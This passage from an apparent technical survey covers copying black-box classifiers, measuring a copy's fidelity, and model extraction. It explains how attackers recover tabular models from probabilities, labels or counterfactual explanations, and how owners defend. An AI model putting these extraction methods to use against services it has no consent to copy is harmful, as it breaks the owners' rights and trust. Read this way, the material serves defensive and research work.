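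Jiménez and Pujol also count wins across a range of α values. With the medium network, distance copying beats label copying on fidelity in 16 of 18 cases, which is surprising because its median improvement in the million-point comparison was only 0.2% at the best α. The results probably differ because the copies in the win counts learned from the grouped algorithm's clustered points. Distance copying needs these clusters, but label copying would do better with points spread over the whole region.

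### Did both methods get the same number of queries?

The published curves plot errors against the number of training points, not the number of queries. With equal numbers of points in the inner and outer balls, a distance copy needs two million queries for a million training points, while a label copy needs one million. But Jiménez and Pujol also mention a limited budget of synthetic data, and they attribute the grouped algorithm's lead over the individual one to its denser labelled points. This suggests that the extra queries used up part of the budget in at least that comparison.

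If the methods trained on the same number of points, label copying did better on the UCI data despite using fewer queries. If they used the same number of queries, part of its advantage may have come from having more training points. A fair test would give the methods the same number of queries and let the label copy spread all of its queries across the input region.

Distance copying could still be worthwhile for an owner who wants the copy to flag inputs close to the boundary. The predicted distances were accurate on the synthetic data, with an average error of 0.01 to 0.04 for the grouped algorithm, but on the UCI data the error rose to between 0.15 and 0.44. A predicted distance also doesn't guarantee that changes to the input smaller than that distance will leave the label unchanged. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that a score provides this guarantee if it never changes faster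 than its input. Training on signed distances encourages this property but doesn't enforce it, and even a guaranteed score would describe the copy's boundary rather than the original's.

### Other ways to get richer targets

Some richer targets need no new queries. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) reviews several ways to turn hard labels into soft ones. One compares an input's label with those of its neighbours. In the toy example with many uniform queries, 60% of the queries within 0.05 of 0.31 are positive, compared with 40% around 0.29 and 100% around 0.45. These percentages give some of the information a signed distance would, but only if there are enough queries nearby. Another method, label smoothing, lowers the probability of the labelled class from 1 to a fixed value such as 0.95. It gives 0.31 and 0.45 the same target, so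 it adds no information about the boundary.

For originals with several classes, Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, turns distances into soft labels. The copier estimates the distance r_n from an image to its boundary with every other class n, and gives closer classes a higher probability. Class n gets the score (1/r_n)/S², where S is the sum of 1/r over all the other classes. The image's own class gets 1/S, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. With only two classes, both scores equal the distance to the single boundary, so the soft label is always 50–50 and the formula can't be used for the toy classifier.

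Wang tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A small network trained on the correct labels alone reached 72.2% accuracy. Adding the original's real probabilities raised this to 73.1%, and adding soft labels built from distances raised it to 73.8%. Higher accuracy doesn't show that the copy was more faithful to the original. The copier also had the original's training data, and finding the distances for the best result took between 1,000 and 20,000 queries. A simpler bisection with about 100 queries gave 72.9%.

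A larger copy trained without any real images reached only 59.5% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for the original. Wang generated 80,000 synthetic images for this test. At 5,000 queries per image, their soft labels alone would take 400 million queries.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoid this drawback in *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation* by training two copies. The first learns from the original's hard labels on synthetic images. The final copy learns from those labels and from the first copy's scores for each class. The method beat earlier label-only methods on 11 of 12 image data sets, by 21 percentage points on one with high-resolution photographs. But it also generates more varied images, which may account for much of the gain. The first copy's scores can make training easier, but they contain no new information about the original and can pass on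 the first copy's mistakes.

A copy can also learn from pairs of similar inputs that the original labels differently. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) trained one student on a set of examples, and another on half as many examples plus a slightly changed version of each that the original put in a different class. The student trained on pairs matched the original's boundary more closely. *COFFEQA* (2026) extends the idea to question answering. A copier that sees only labels can make such pairs by bisection, but would learn less from them, because it lacks the original's probabilities for each input, which the students in the 2025 experiment also saw.

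## How can one tell whether a copy is faithful?

The most direct test of a copy's faithfulness is how often it disagrees with the original on inputs like those it will receive in use. An evaluator without such inputs must use synthetic ones, but in the credit-scoring cases below, the two kinds of input sometimes gave very different disagreement rates. The Lending Club copy showed that accuracy is a poor substitute for either measurement.

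### What an evaluator can measure

The available measures depend on what the evaluator has:

| The evaluator has | Measure | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Query access to the original | Disagreement on fresh synthetic inputs | How often the two differ under the query distribution |
| Query access and real inputs | Disagreement on real inputs | How often replacing the original would change a decision |
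| Real inputs with correct labels | Copy accuracy | How often the copy is right |
| Query access and the original's known accuracy | Estimated copy accuracy | How often the copy is right, without using real inputs |

Measuring how often the copy disagrees with the original on real inputs doesn't require correct labels, because the original can label the inputs, as Mozilla points out. A lender could test a copy on old loan applications even if nobody had recorded which loans were repaid.

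Mozilla adds a fifth measure, *replacement capability*, which is the copy's accuracy divided by the original's. It recommends this measure for owners who want equal performance but don't need identical decisions. An inaccurate copy can still have a high value if the original is inaccurate too. The echocardiogram classifier was right 30% of the time and its tree copy 33%, which gives a replacement capability of 1.1. Mozilla's software can also compute the ratio on synthetic data, according to the *presc.copies package* documentation. If the original supplied the labels, its accuracy on them is 1 by definition, so the ratio equals one minus the fidelity error.

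An average can also hide errors concentrated in a small group. If the two models disagree on a share R of all cases, they may disagree on up to R/s of the cases in a group that makes up a share s of the total. With 2% disagreement overall, up to 40% of the decisions could change in a group that makes up 5% of applicants. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations of AI models, lists 34 works that compare a substitute model's outputs with the original's. It notes that fidelity can be computed separately for each class when class sizes differ.

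### Estimating accuracy without real data

An owner who has lost the data may still know how accurate the original was. Unceta and colleagues combine that figure, A_O, with the disagreement on synthetic inputs, R_Z, to estimate the copy's accuracy:

estimated copy accuracy = A_O × (1 − R_Z)

This would be right if the copy disagreed with the original as often on real inputs as on synthetic ones, disagreed equally often whether the original was right or wrong, and was never right when the two disagreed. The last condition is far too pessimistic with two classes, because when the two classifiers disagree, one of them must be right.

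A safer statement needs only the disagreement R on the same inputs as the accuracies. Where the two models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ only because of the inputs on which they disagree. The copy's accuracy A_C therefore satisfies

A_O − R ≤ A_C ≤ A_O + R

Suppose again that the correct label in the toy example is positive between 0.3 and 0.7, so that the original's accuracy is 0.90. The copy that is positive on [0.27, 0.63] disagrees with the original on 6% of inputs, so its accuracy must lie between 0.84 and 0.96. Its actual accuracy is 0.90, but the formula A_O × (1 − R) gives 0.846. In general, the formula gives a value only (1 − A_O) × R above the lowest possible accuracy, so it is close to a worst case whenever the original is accurate.

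That pessimism would be harmless if synthetic and real disagreement were similar. Unceta and colleagues call the estimate reliable overall and observe that it is usually too low. But some of their results on the UCI data sets show large errors in both directions. The synthetic disagreement in this table follows from their estimates:

| Data set and copy | Original's accuracy | Estimated copy accuracy | Measured copy accuracy | Synthetic disagreement | Real disagreement |
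|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, logistic | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 32% | 6% |
| Wine, logistic | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 24% | 8% |
| Chess endgames, tree | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 4% | 11% |
| Musk-2, forest | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 19% | 44% |

In the first two rows, most of the copy's mistakes lie where there are few real cases, so they reduce accuracy only slightly. In the last two, real cases are concentrated where the copy is worse than average. Someone with only synthetic inputs can't tell which situation applies.

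The upper limit, A_O + R, also allows a copy to be more accurate than the original, as the iris copy was with 0.95 against 0.93. That gain averaged only about half a flower in a test set of 30. Jiménez and Pujol give a stronger example, in which the original had overfitted two overlapping classes. Copies trained on signed distances smoothed its boundary and were consistently more accurate than both the original and a copy trained on labels. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have counted those changes in behaviour as success.

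### The mortgage loans

BBVA's mortgage data allow a closer comparison, because Unceta and colleagues copied several models of the same 1,328 loans. In the first experiment, the original was a whole pipeline. An analyst's step combined raw attributes into four new ones, such as the ratio of the property's value to the monthly instalment, and a logistic regression used these with the applicant's age and economic level. The copy was a decision tree that took the raw attributes directly, so that a person could trace a decision to facts about the applicant. Unceta and colleagues trained the tree on a million uniform queries, tested it on another million and on the held-out fifth of the real loans, and repeated the procedure 100 times.

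The copy disagreed with the pipeline on 3.5% of synthetic inputs and 15% of real loans. Its accuracy on the real loans was 0.71, compared with 0.77 for the pipeline. One can tell from the accuracies alone that the synthetic figure was misleading, because two models that disagree on 3.5% of loans can differ in accuracy by at most 0.035. The pipeline was right and the copy wrong on about 10.5% of the real loans, and the reverse was true on about 4.5%.

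More test queries would hardly change the 3.5% error estimate, because with a million of them the sampling error is already only about 0.02 percentage points. Unceta and colleagues suggest that more synthetic samples would make the estimate more reliable. More training queries might improve the copy, but its error would still be measured on the wrong inputs, because many uniform queries describe impossible loans, such as one that pairs a postcode with the wrong municipality.

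The second experiment skipped the analyst's step and copied gradient-boosted trees. In a separate paper on risk mitigation, Unceta and colleagues copied boosted trees for the same loans with normal queries, balanced by class, and limited the size of some copies:

| Original and copy | Queries | Synthetic disagreement | Real disagreement | Copy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, full tree | uniform | 3.5% | 15% | 0.71 |
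| Boosted trees, full tree | uniform | 9% | 9% | 0.74 |
| Boosted trees, full tree | normal | 17% | 10.5% | 0.73 |
| Boosted trees, tree of depth 3 | normal | 21% | 12.5% | 0.72 |
| Boosted trees, tree of depth 1 | normal | 30% | 29% | 0.62 |
| Boosted trees, logistic regression | normal | 13% | 9.5% | 0.76 |

On the same loans, the synthetic figure was less than a quarter of the real one in the first row, equal to it in the second, and well above it in the third, so no fixed correction would convert the synthetic figure into the real one.

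For the second experiment, Unceta and colleagues also argue that fidelity was high because the copy nearly reproduced the original's confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination of true and predicted class. On the 266 test loans, the counts were:

| Outcome and prediction | Original | Copy, average of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, predicted to repay | 185 | 188 |
| Repaid, predicted to default | 20 | 17 |
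| Defaulted, predicted to default | 19 | 13 |
| Defaulted, predicted to repay | 42 | 48 |

(The paper swaps the names of the two kinds of error. Only this reading matches the 77% of borrowers who repaid.)

These totals don't show whether the two models flagged the same borrowers. The copy flagged 17 borrowers who repaid, and anywhere from none to all of them could be among the 20 that the original flagged. Across the whole table, the two models could disagree on as few as 9 borrowers (3%) or as many as 69 (26%). The original flagged 39 borrowers in total and the copy only 30, so the copy must have cleared at least 9 of those 39, or 23%. A bank that uses the model to detect risky loans would care more about this figure than about overall agreement, which would hide it.

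### Equal accuracy, different decisions

The Lending Club copy and its original both had an accuracy of 0.63 but disagreed on 45% of real loans. Unceta and colleagues had trained the original on batches with equal numbers of good and bad loans and set it to detect both kinds at similar rates.

With two classes, every disagreement makes exactly one model right. If the accuracies are equal, each model must be right in half of the disagreements, which is 22.5% of all loans. If the published accuracies and disagreement describe the same loans, the rest follows by subtraction:

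| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 40.5% | 22.5% |
| Original wrong | 22.5% | 14.5% |

Each model classifies 63% of loans correctly (40.5% + 22.5%). Two classifiers with this accuracy could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 74% of loans.

If the copy disagreed with the original on 45% of all 887,379 loans, about 400,000 labels would change. About 200,000 borrowers whom the original had classified correctly would get the wrong label, and about as many whom it had misclassified would get the right one. The lender's overall accuracy would stay the same, but one model could easily reject an applicant the other approved. The copy misclassified 36% of the loans that the original got right, almost the same as its 37% error rate on all loans. So knowing that the original had judged an applicant correctly would barely help predict whether the copy would.

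The copy also differed from the original in a way that the accuracy figure didn't show. Unceta and colleagues report that it detected one class as well as the original did and the other about 20% less well. They don't say which class it detected less well, but it must have been the bad loans. Good loans make up 92% of the data, so a loss of that size among them would have lowered the accuracy far below 0.63.

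The estimated copy accuracy was 0.603, close to the true 0.63, but only because two errors cancelled. The formula used the 4% disagreement on synthetic inputs. With the real disagreement of 45%, it would have given 0.35.

Two models can be similar in aggregate but disagree on individual cases, even if neither is a copy of the other. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) compares two such models for selective college admissions. They placed 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, though many of these differences were small. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) distinguishes accuracy from agreement in medical diagnosis. Accuracy compares a prediction with the truth, while agreement shows whether an equally good model would have made a different prediction. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*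 (2026) finds that disagreement depends on how much the models' predictions overlap and can be far milder than a worst-case analysis suggests, so an owner has to measure it for the copy in question.

### What a test without disagreements guarantees

Suppose the evaluator sends N fresh random queries and finds no disagreement. As in the realisable bound, a copy with fidelity error ε passes such a test with probability at most e^(−εN), which falls below 5% once ε exceeds ln(20)/N, or about 3/N. So, with 95% confidence,

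fidelity error < 3/N

After 300 queries without a disagreement, the 95% confidence limit on the copy's error is about 1%, and after a million it is about three in a million. The 95% means that a copy with an error above the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time. A single disagreement in N queries raises the limit from about 3/N to about 4.7/N.

The evaluator must choose the copy before drawing the queries, because choosing among copies afterwards weakens the result. If the evaluator tests twenty copies on the same N queries and keeps one that passes, the 95% confidence limit doubles to about 6/N.

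Even then, the guarantee covers only the average error, and any finite random test can miss a small region where the two models disagree. Suppose the toy classifier also returned "positive" between 0.9 and 0.9000001. A million uniform queries would all miss this region about 90% of the time. More queries would probably find it, but for any N, N random queries will all miss a region of probability 0.05/N at least 95% of the time, even if the models disagree everywhere inside it.

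Every real case can fall in a region that queries almost never reach. Suppose the original classifier takes 30 attributes, the queries are drawn uniformly and independently over each attribute's range, and every real case has all its attributes in the middle half of those ranges. The chance that a query lands in that middle region is 1 in 2^30, or about one in a billion, so a million queries would almost certainly all miss it. A copy could therefore be wrong on every real case and still pass a test that uses those queries.

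The earlier bound for a change of distribution carries the 3/N limit over to real inputs. If c is the largest density ratio, the most by which any input is likelier in use than among the queries, then with the same confidence

fidelity error in use < 3c/N

To guarantee an error below 1%, the evaluator needs 300c queries without a disagreement. In the 30-attribute example, c is at least 2^30, so the evaluator would need more than 300 billion queries. If some real inputs could never occur among the queries, no finite c exists and the test guarantees nothing about those inputs.

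In practice, the evaluator rarely knows c. The mortgage pipeline's disagreement rates of 3.5% and 15% imply that c is at least 4, but calculating this required the real loans. Anyone who has real inputs can test the copy on them directly. If the copy agrees with the original on 300 randomly chosen real inputs, this gives the 1% guarantee without a density ratio, and it can be more informative than a test on a million synthetic inputs.

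Real inputs can go out of date, though. If no group of applicants, however defined, changes its share of the total by more than 5 percentage points, the disagreement rate can change by at most 5 points. A new product aimed at younger borrowers could easily cause a larger shift, and the owner would then need to test the copy again.

### Auditing a black box through a copy

A copy can also help someone examine an original that they can't open. The project description for the copying software in PRESC, which Mozilla's Data Science team maintains, proposes using copies to audit deployed models, correct their shortcomings and improve them without the original data. NLnet's *PRESC Classifier Copies Package* records that the work ran from April 2021 to October 2022, with money from a European Commission programme.

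The paper on risk mitigation also considers a company that won't let auditors see its model because the design is a trade secret, but could publish a copy instead. Unceta and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders might not trust the copy to be faithful, and say that the company would have to disclose which family of models it came from. That helps, but a suitable family can also contain bad copies, so auditors need to query the original themselves, on inputs they choose. If the company chose the inputs, it could leave out the applicants whom the two models treat differently.

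Auditors also need to measure fidelity in each group they care about. Suppose they are checking whether a model approves a lower share of a group that makes up 2% of applicants. A copy that disagrees with the original on only 1% of applicants could disagree on half of that group. The copy could then approve the group and other applicants at equal rates, even if the original's rates differ by 50 percentage points.

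An auditor can check a suspicious pattern in the copy more easily than the absence of one. If the copy rejects an applicant and approves an otherwise identical one of a different gender, the auditor can find out whether the original does the same with two queries, even if the copy is poor. But if the copy never treats such a pair differently, the original still might, for applicants on whom the two classifiers disagree.

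### What the copy's reasons reveal

People often want a copy because they can read its rules, which they then treat as an explanation of the original. In the mortgage results, a tree of depth 3 was easy to read because it tested at most three conditions per applicant, but it disagreed with the boosted trees on one real loan in eight. Unceta and colleagues suggest giving clients explanations based on small trees like this. With this tree, one client in eight would receive an explanation of a decision that the original didn't make. The bank can detect these cases by running both models on the client before sending an explanation.

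Even when a copy makes the same decisions as the original, it may make them for different reasons. Suppose the toy classifier gets a second input g, which it ignores, and that in every real case g is 1 when x is between 0.3 and 0.6, and 0 otherwise. A copy that uses only g agrees with the original on every real case, but it wrongly suggests that g determines the original's decisions. The query x = 0.45 with g = 0 exposes the difference, because the original returns "positive" and the copy returns "negative". The real data contains no such case, so an auditor who wants to know which inputs matter needs unrealistic queries as well as realistic ones.

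*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a credit-scoring example from earlier work in which two models made identical predictions on all the data. Gender influenced one model, while the other relied on income and tax history. An auditor who tried to copy the first model and got the second would have seen matching predictions and missed the influence of gender.

In the mortgage study, the boosted trees and their copy agreed on the most important attributes. A separate analysis, which varied the inputs to see how much each affected the prediction, also gave fairly similar results for both models. This is better evidence than agreement on decisions alone, but it supports only broad claims about which attributes matter. Unceta and colleagues also found that copies trained on different synthetic sets had different splitting rules, and the variation grew with tree depth.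 If repeated copies of one original have different rules, the rules in any single copy can't all be facts about the original.

In a related study of language models, *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models yes/no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time to see how each model's confidence changed. They scored agreement between pairs of models from 0 to 1, using the squared correlation. The median score was 0.72 for confidence in the answers but only 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. Attention patterns, which record how strongly a model links different parts of a text, matched closely between models but were almost no help in predicting which sentences affected another model's answer. None of these models was trained to copy another, so a trained copy might agree more closely with its original. The gap between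 the two medians reversed on questions that both models answered correctly, which suggests that part of it came from how the researchers pooled the questions.

A copy can be faithful to the original without accurately predicting what the original was built to predict. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear models to neural networks that predict numbers. Some reproduced a network's outputs closely but lost the accuracy gains that had made the network worth using. In several cases they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

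The best test so far of auditing through queries is in Liu and Yang (2026), *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models to predict the outcomes of stroke patients, then made 24 altered versions, each with one deliberate flaw. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump in risk. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited every version three times without knowing about the flaws. It could only send inputs and receive the model's numerical score, which is more informative than a hard label. In each audit it also wrote a simple substitute model, and these substitutes explained 97.6% of the variation in the scores on average.

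GPT-6 Astra found the deliberate flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A program written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24, so the task didn't require a language model. The flaws were also large, affecting subgroups of 6% to 13% of patients and lowering a true predicted risk of 50% to 27%. A flaw confined to one patient in 100,000 would be much harder to find.

The audits also produced many false or minor alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test chosen in advance. Most of these were real but small jumps in the model's score. However, 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. An auditor can filter out such mistakes, since checking a report takes only more queries to the original.

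Queries can't show whether an unexpected pattern in the model also holds in patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 surprising relationships in the models without deliberate flaws. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables.

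## What does this view say about model theft and its prevention?

Model extraction uses the same procedure as copying, but without the owner's consent. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, define it much like copying. An attacker knows a family of models that contains the original, sends at most q queries, and outputs a model. The attack succeeds if that model's error is at most ε with high probability. Any learning method that may query arbitrary inputs is therefore also an extraction attack that uses the same number of queries.

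### How the assumptions differ

| | Copying | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a query | close to zero | usually a fee |
| Visibility | the owner knows and agrees | the owner may watch for attacks and block them |
| Type of original | unknown | often known or guessed |
| Related data | none, only the attributes and their ranges | anything from none to a sample of similar cases |
| Answers | hard labels | labels, often with probabilities or explanations |

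The attacker has less freedom to send queries than a copier, but often starts with more information and learns more from each answer.

Query fees do little to prevent people from copying simple models. Chandrasekaran and colleagues listed Amazon's price at the time as $0.0001 per query, so the million queries that Unceta and colleagues used for each copy would have cost $100.

Knowing the original's family matters more. Suppose the original takes one input and labels 0.2 negative and 0.5 positive. An attacker who knows that the original has a single threshold can conclude that everything below 0.2 is negative and everything above 0.5 is positive. If the original could be any interval, like the toy classifier, the same two labels would not determine the class of 0.8. Knowing the family also puts the attacker in the realisable case, which needs far fewer queries.

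Experiments in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) support this. Substitutes for decision trees and random forests were more faithful when they came from the original's own model family than when they were neural networks, but also knowing the original's training settings gave no further advantage.

### Three things a thief might want

A thief who wants to avoid the cost of developing a model only needs a copy as accurate as the original. The Lending Club copy would be good enough, despite its low fidelity.

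Equal behaviour is a stricter goal. It matters to someone who wants to use the copy to find inputs that fool the original, because a weakness in the copy is useful only if the original shares it. Khouna and colleagues call a copy *functionally equivalent* if it gives the same label as the original on every possible input.

Recovering the exact parameters is an even stricter goal, and labels can't always determine them. Multiplying all the weights of a logistic regression by ten makes its probabilities more extreme but doesn't change any labels. Even a perfect attack on a neural network can't recover the original order of its hidden units.

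### Solving for the parameters

Some originals reveal their parameters after a handful of answers. A logistic regression with d inputs computes

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b)))

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns this into a linear equation:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

Each exact probability gives one equation in the d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 answers determine all the parameters if the equations are independent. With two inputs, for example, the three queried points must not lie on one line.

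Suppose a logistic regression with one input returns probabilities of 0.119 at x = 0.2 and 0.731 at x = 0.5. The log-odds are −2 and 1, so the weight is 3/0.3 = 10, the intercept is −4, and the boundary is at x = 0.4. With only the labels, an attacker would know just that the boundary lies between 0.2 and 0.5. They could narrow that range by bisection, but they could not determine the weight from any number of labels.

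In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues solved equations to copy models from prediction services that returned confidence scores. They also reconstructed decision trees from services that identified the leaf each input reached. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later showed that labels alone are enough to approximate a linear classifier well. Their method takes about 2d × log(1/ε) queries, where d is the number of inputs and ε is the distance between the true and estimated directions of the boundary. With 20 inputs and an ε of 0.01, that is at most a few hundred labels, compared with the 21 exact probabilities needed for equation solving.

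### When one explanation gives away a linear classifier

A *counterfactual explanation* for a given input is the closest input that the model puts in a different class. A rejected loan applicant, for instance, might learn the smallest change in income and debt that would have led to approval.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that a single such answer can reveal the whole boundary of a linear classifier. Suppose the original returns "positive" when 3x₁ + 4x₂ is at least 5. The point on the boundary closest to (0, 0) is (0.6, 0.8). The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the boundary must be the line through (0.6, 0.8) perpendicular to that path:

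0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 1

This is the equation of the original boundary with both sides divided by 5. The label of (0, 0) shows which side of the boundary is negative. The explanation gives both the length and direction of the path, whereas a signed distance would have given only the length.

The result needs several conditions:

- The attacker knows how the service measures distance, and the measure is smooth (differentiable everywhere except at zero), as straight-line distance is.
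- The answer is exactly the closest point, not an approximation.
- Every attribute can take any real value.
- The queried input isn't already on the boundary.

If the service instead adds up the absolute changes in each attribute, the closest point to (0, 0) is (0, 1.25), because changing x₂ alone gives the smallest total. This gives one point on the boundary but doesn't determine its slope. For measures that aren't smooth, Otto and colleagues prove that p + 1 explanations are enough for p attributes, as long as the first input queried isn't on the boundary.

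Limits on the attributes can also mislead an attacker. If x₂ can't exceed 0.5, the closest allowed point under straight-line distance is (1, 0.5), and an attacker who applied the right-angle rule would get a boundary with the wrong slope. Real credit models have categories and attributes that an applicant can't change, and many services compute explanations by approximate methods, so the one-answer result applies directly to few of them.

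### Query guarantees for decision trees

Khouna and colleagues use counterfactual explanations to reconstruct decision trees and random forests exactly. They query the centre of a region and request the closest input within that region that has a different label. If there is one, they split the region at the point where the label changes and repeat the process on both parts. Otherwise, the whole region has one label.

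On the toy classifier, the method starts at 0.5, which is positive. The closest negative input is just above 0.6, so the method splits the range there. The upper part is entirely negative. The centre of the lower part is 0.3, and the closest negative input is just below it, so the method makes its second split there. The two remaining parts each have a single label, so the method has found the exact classifier with five requests.

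Five requests is also the minimum that could confirm the answer for someone who already knew it. Khouna and colleagues measure efficiency by comparing the number of requests a method makes with this minimum. With more attributes, the worst case is much less efficient. If a tree uses ten attributes with three split values each, the method may need about 2.1 million requests, while someone who knew the tree might need only 61 to confirm it. No other method that repeatedly divides the input space in this way has a better worst-case ratio.

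Ordinary trees were much easier to copy. In the experiments, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the 2016 attack based on leaf identities. However, it relies on a service that finds the exact closest counterfactual inside any region the attacker specifies. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CUTPURSE* that deployed services rarely offer this.

Khouna and colleagues also trained substitutes on counterfactuals in the usual way, without the exact reconstruction. These substitutes were more faithful when the counterfactuals came from an approximate method than when they were optimal, probably because the approximate ones were more varied and didn't all lie next to the boundary.

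### What is hard about extraction?

A hardness result protects an owner only if it applies to what the thief wants to do. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, study the recovery of a neural network's weights from labels alone. The networks are made of ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Carlini and colleagues had earlier proposed an attack that finds a neuron's weights by locating inputs at which its output switches between zero and positive. They claimed that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

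Ito and colleagues found neurons in trained networks that are almost always active. The number of queries needed to see one switch off grew exponentially with the network's depth. If the attacker leaves such a neuron out, the errors carry over into later layers and the attack fails.

This obstacle makes it hard to find the exact weights by this route, but it protects the model's behaviour much less. Ito and colleagues get around it by using later layers to infer the combined effect of the neurons that almost always stay in one state. The reconstructed network gives the same outputs as the original whenever those neurons are in their usual state, so a thief who wants a working copy loses almost nothing.

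Ajarra and Basu (2026) give a different kind of hardness result in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*. Their auditor sees only the difference between a model's decisions on two people from different groups. They state that recovering the model from these answers is NP-hard, but their proof covers a narrower problem. They show that, given finite lists of candidate models and allowed queries, deciding whether some set of at most B queries can distinguish all the candidates is NP-complete.

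An attacker doesn't need the smallest set of queries that identifies the model. In the examples constructed for the proof, sending every allowed query always identifies the model, and this is fast because the number of allowed queries is part of the problem's size. The theorem therefore shows that planning an attack with the fewest possible queries is hard, which matters only if the number of queries is tightly limited.

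NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out that solvers routinely handle large instances of NP-hard problems, and that mixed-integer linear programming solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Pseudorandom functions provide a stronger barrier because they protect behaviour too.

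### Defences and the risk formula

A thief trains a copy by minimising the empirical fidelity error, which is the average loss between the copy's answers and those the owner gave to N queries z_j. To hinder this, the owner can make the answers less informative, limit N, block suspicious inputs z_j, or give some wrong answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies the trade-off between protecting a model and keeping it useful as a central difficulty for such defences.

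#### Coarser answers

Rounding the probabilities is the mildest option. For the logistic regression with its boundary at 0.4, the same two queries give these estimates:

| Answers at 0.2 and 0.5 | Estimated boundary |
|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 0.4 |
| 0.12 and 0.73 | 0.4001 |
| 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.417 |
| Negative and positive | anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5 |

Rounding the returned probabilities to two decimals offers almost no protection here. Returning only labels protects the model more, but the thief then has the same access as the copier, who could often make an accurate copy from labels alone. Withholding the probabilities also keeps honest users from seeing which predictions were close.

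A provider can also give coarser explanations. For linear classifiers with 20 attributes, switching from a smooth distance measure to a non-smooth one raises the number of explanations in the guarantee from one to 21. Otto and colleagues also consider *robust* counterfactuals, which keep their new class under small changes, but the attacker still needs only 21 of these explanations and 21 labels.

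Magara and colleagues tested whether withholding part of an explanation stops extraction. They studied LIME and SHAP, two common tools that rank attributes by their influence on a prediction. LIME also returns a range containing the attribute's value, and an attacker can use the ends of that range as values for new queries. In tests on six data sets and five types of original classifier, the rankings gave no systematic advantage over choosing attributes at random. Using the ends of the ranges raised fidelity by up to 41 percentage points.

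By default, however, LIME takes those range ends from the quartiles of a background data set, so they describe that data rather than the model. Attackers who computed quartiles from their own related data gained about as much as those given the range ends. On originals with continuous attributes, a new attack that computed quartiles this way, searched more widely and looked for the boundary was 16.3 percentage points more faithful than the earlier attack without the range ends, and 7 points more faithful than the earlier attack with them. The extra search steps account for some of that lead. All these attackers had related data, received probabilities and knew the type of original, so the results don't show how well withholding the range ends would work against an attacker with less data or information.

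#### Query limits

Query limits protect complicated models better than simple ones. For a family of 2^20 copies, the realisable bound was 1,686 queries. A lender that scores 2,000 applicants a day would exceed any lower limit on its first day. Someone who opens 100 accounts, each limited to 1,000 queries, can still send 100,000 queries.

#### Detecting unusual queries

A provider can also check whether an account's queries are distributed like those of normal users. PRADA, a 2019 system described in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026), raises an alarm when they are not. Uniform queries over 20 attributes would look very unusual, since most would contain combinations of attributes that no real person has.

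Detection therefore constrains the thief's choice of query distribution P_Z. A thief with realistic data can avoid suspicion by sending realistic queries, and the copy will then be most faithful on commercially important inputs. A thief without such data cannot easily produce realistic queries. Detection thus makes related data more useful to a thief but does not make theft impossible.

It also works on one account at a time. Diao and colleagues argue that an attacker can spread queries over hundreds of accounts that each look normal. They cite an Anthropic report of large campaigns of this kind.

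False alarms harm honest customers. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a thief and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then flags about 100 honest customers for every thief it catches. Customers with unusual but genuine cases are the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

#### Random wrong answers

Suppose the owner flips each label of a two-class original independently with probability ρ, whatever the input. A copy with fidelity error R now disagrees with a recorded answer in two situations. Either the copy is wrong and the owner didn't flip the label, or the copy is right and the owner did. The expected error on the altered labels is

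R(1 − ρ) + (1 − R)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R

If the flip probability ρ is below one half, the expected error on the flipped labels rises with the true error R, so the copy with the lowest true error still has the lowest expected error, in both the realisable and the agnostic case. Flipping multiplies the difference in expected error between any two copies by 1 − 2ρ. Random variation falls with the square root of the number of queries, so telling two copies apart takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many queries.

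In the toy example, a thief might have to choose between the perfect copy [0.3, 0.6] and the copy [0.27, 0.63]:

| Share of labels flipped | Expected error, perfect copy | Expected error, other copy | Queries to choose correctly 95% of the time |
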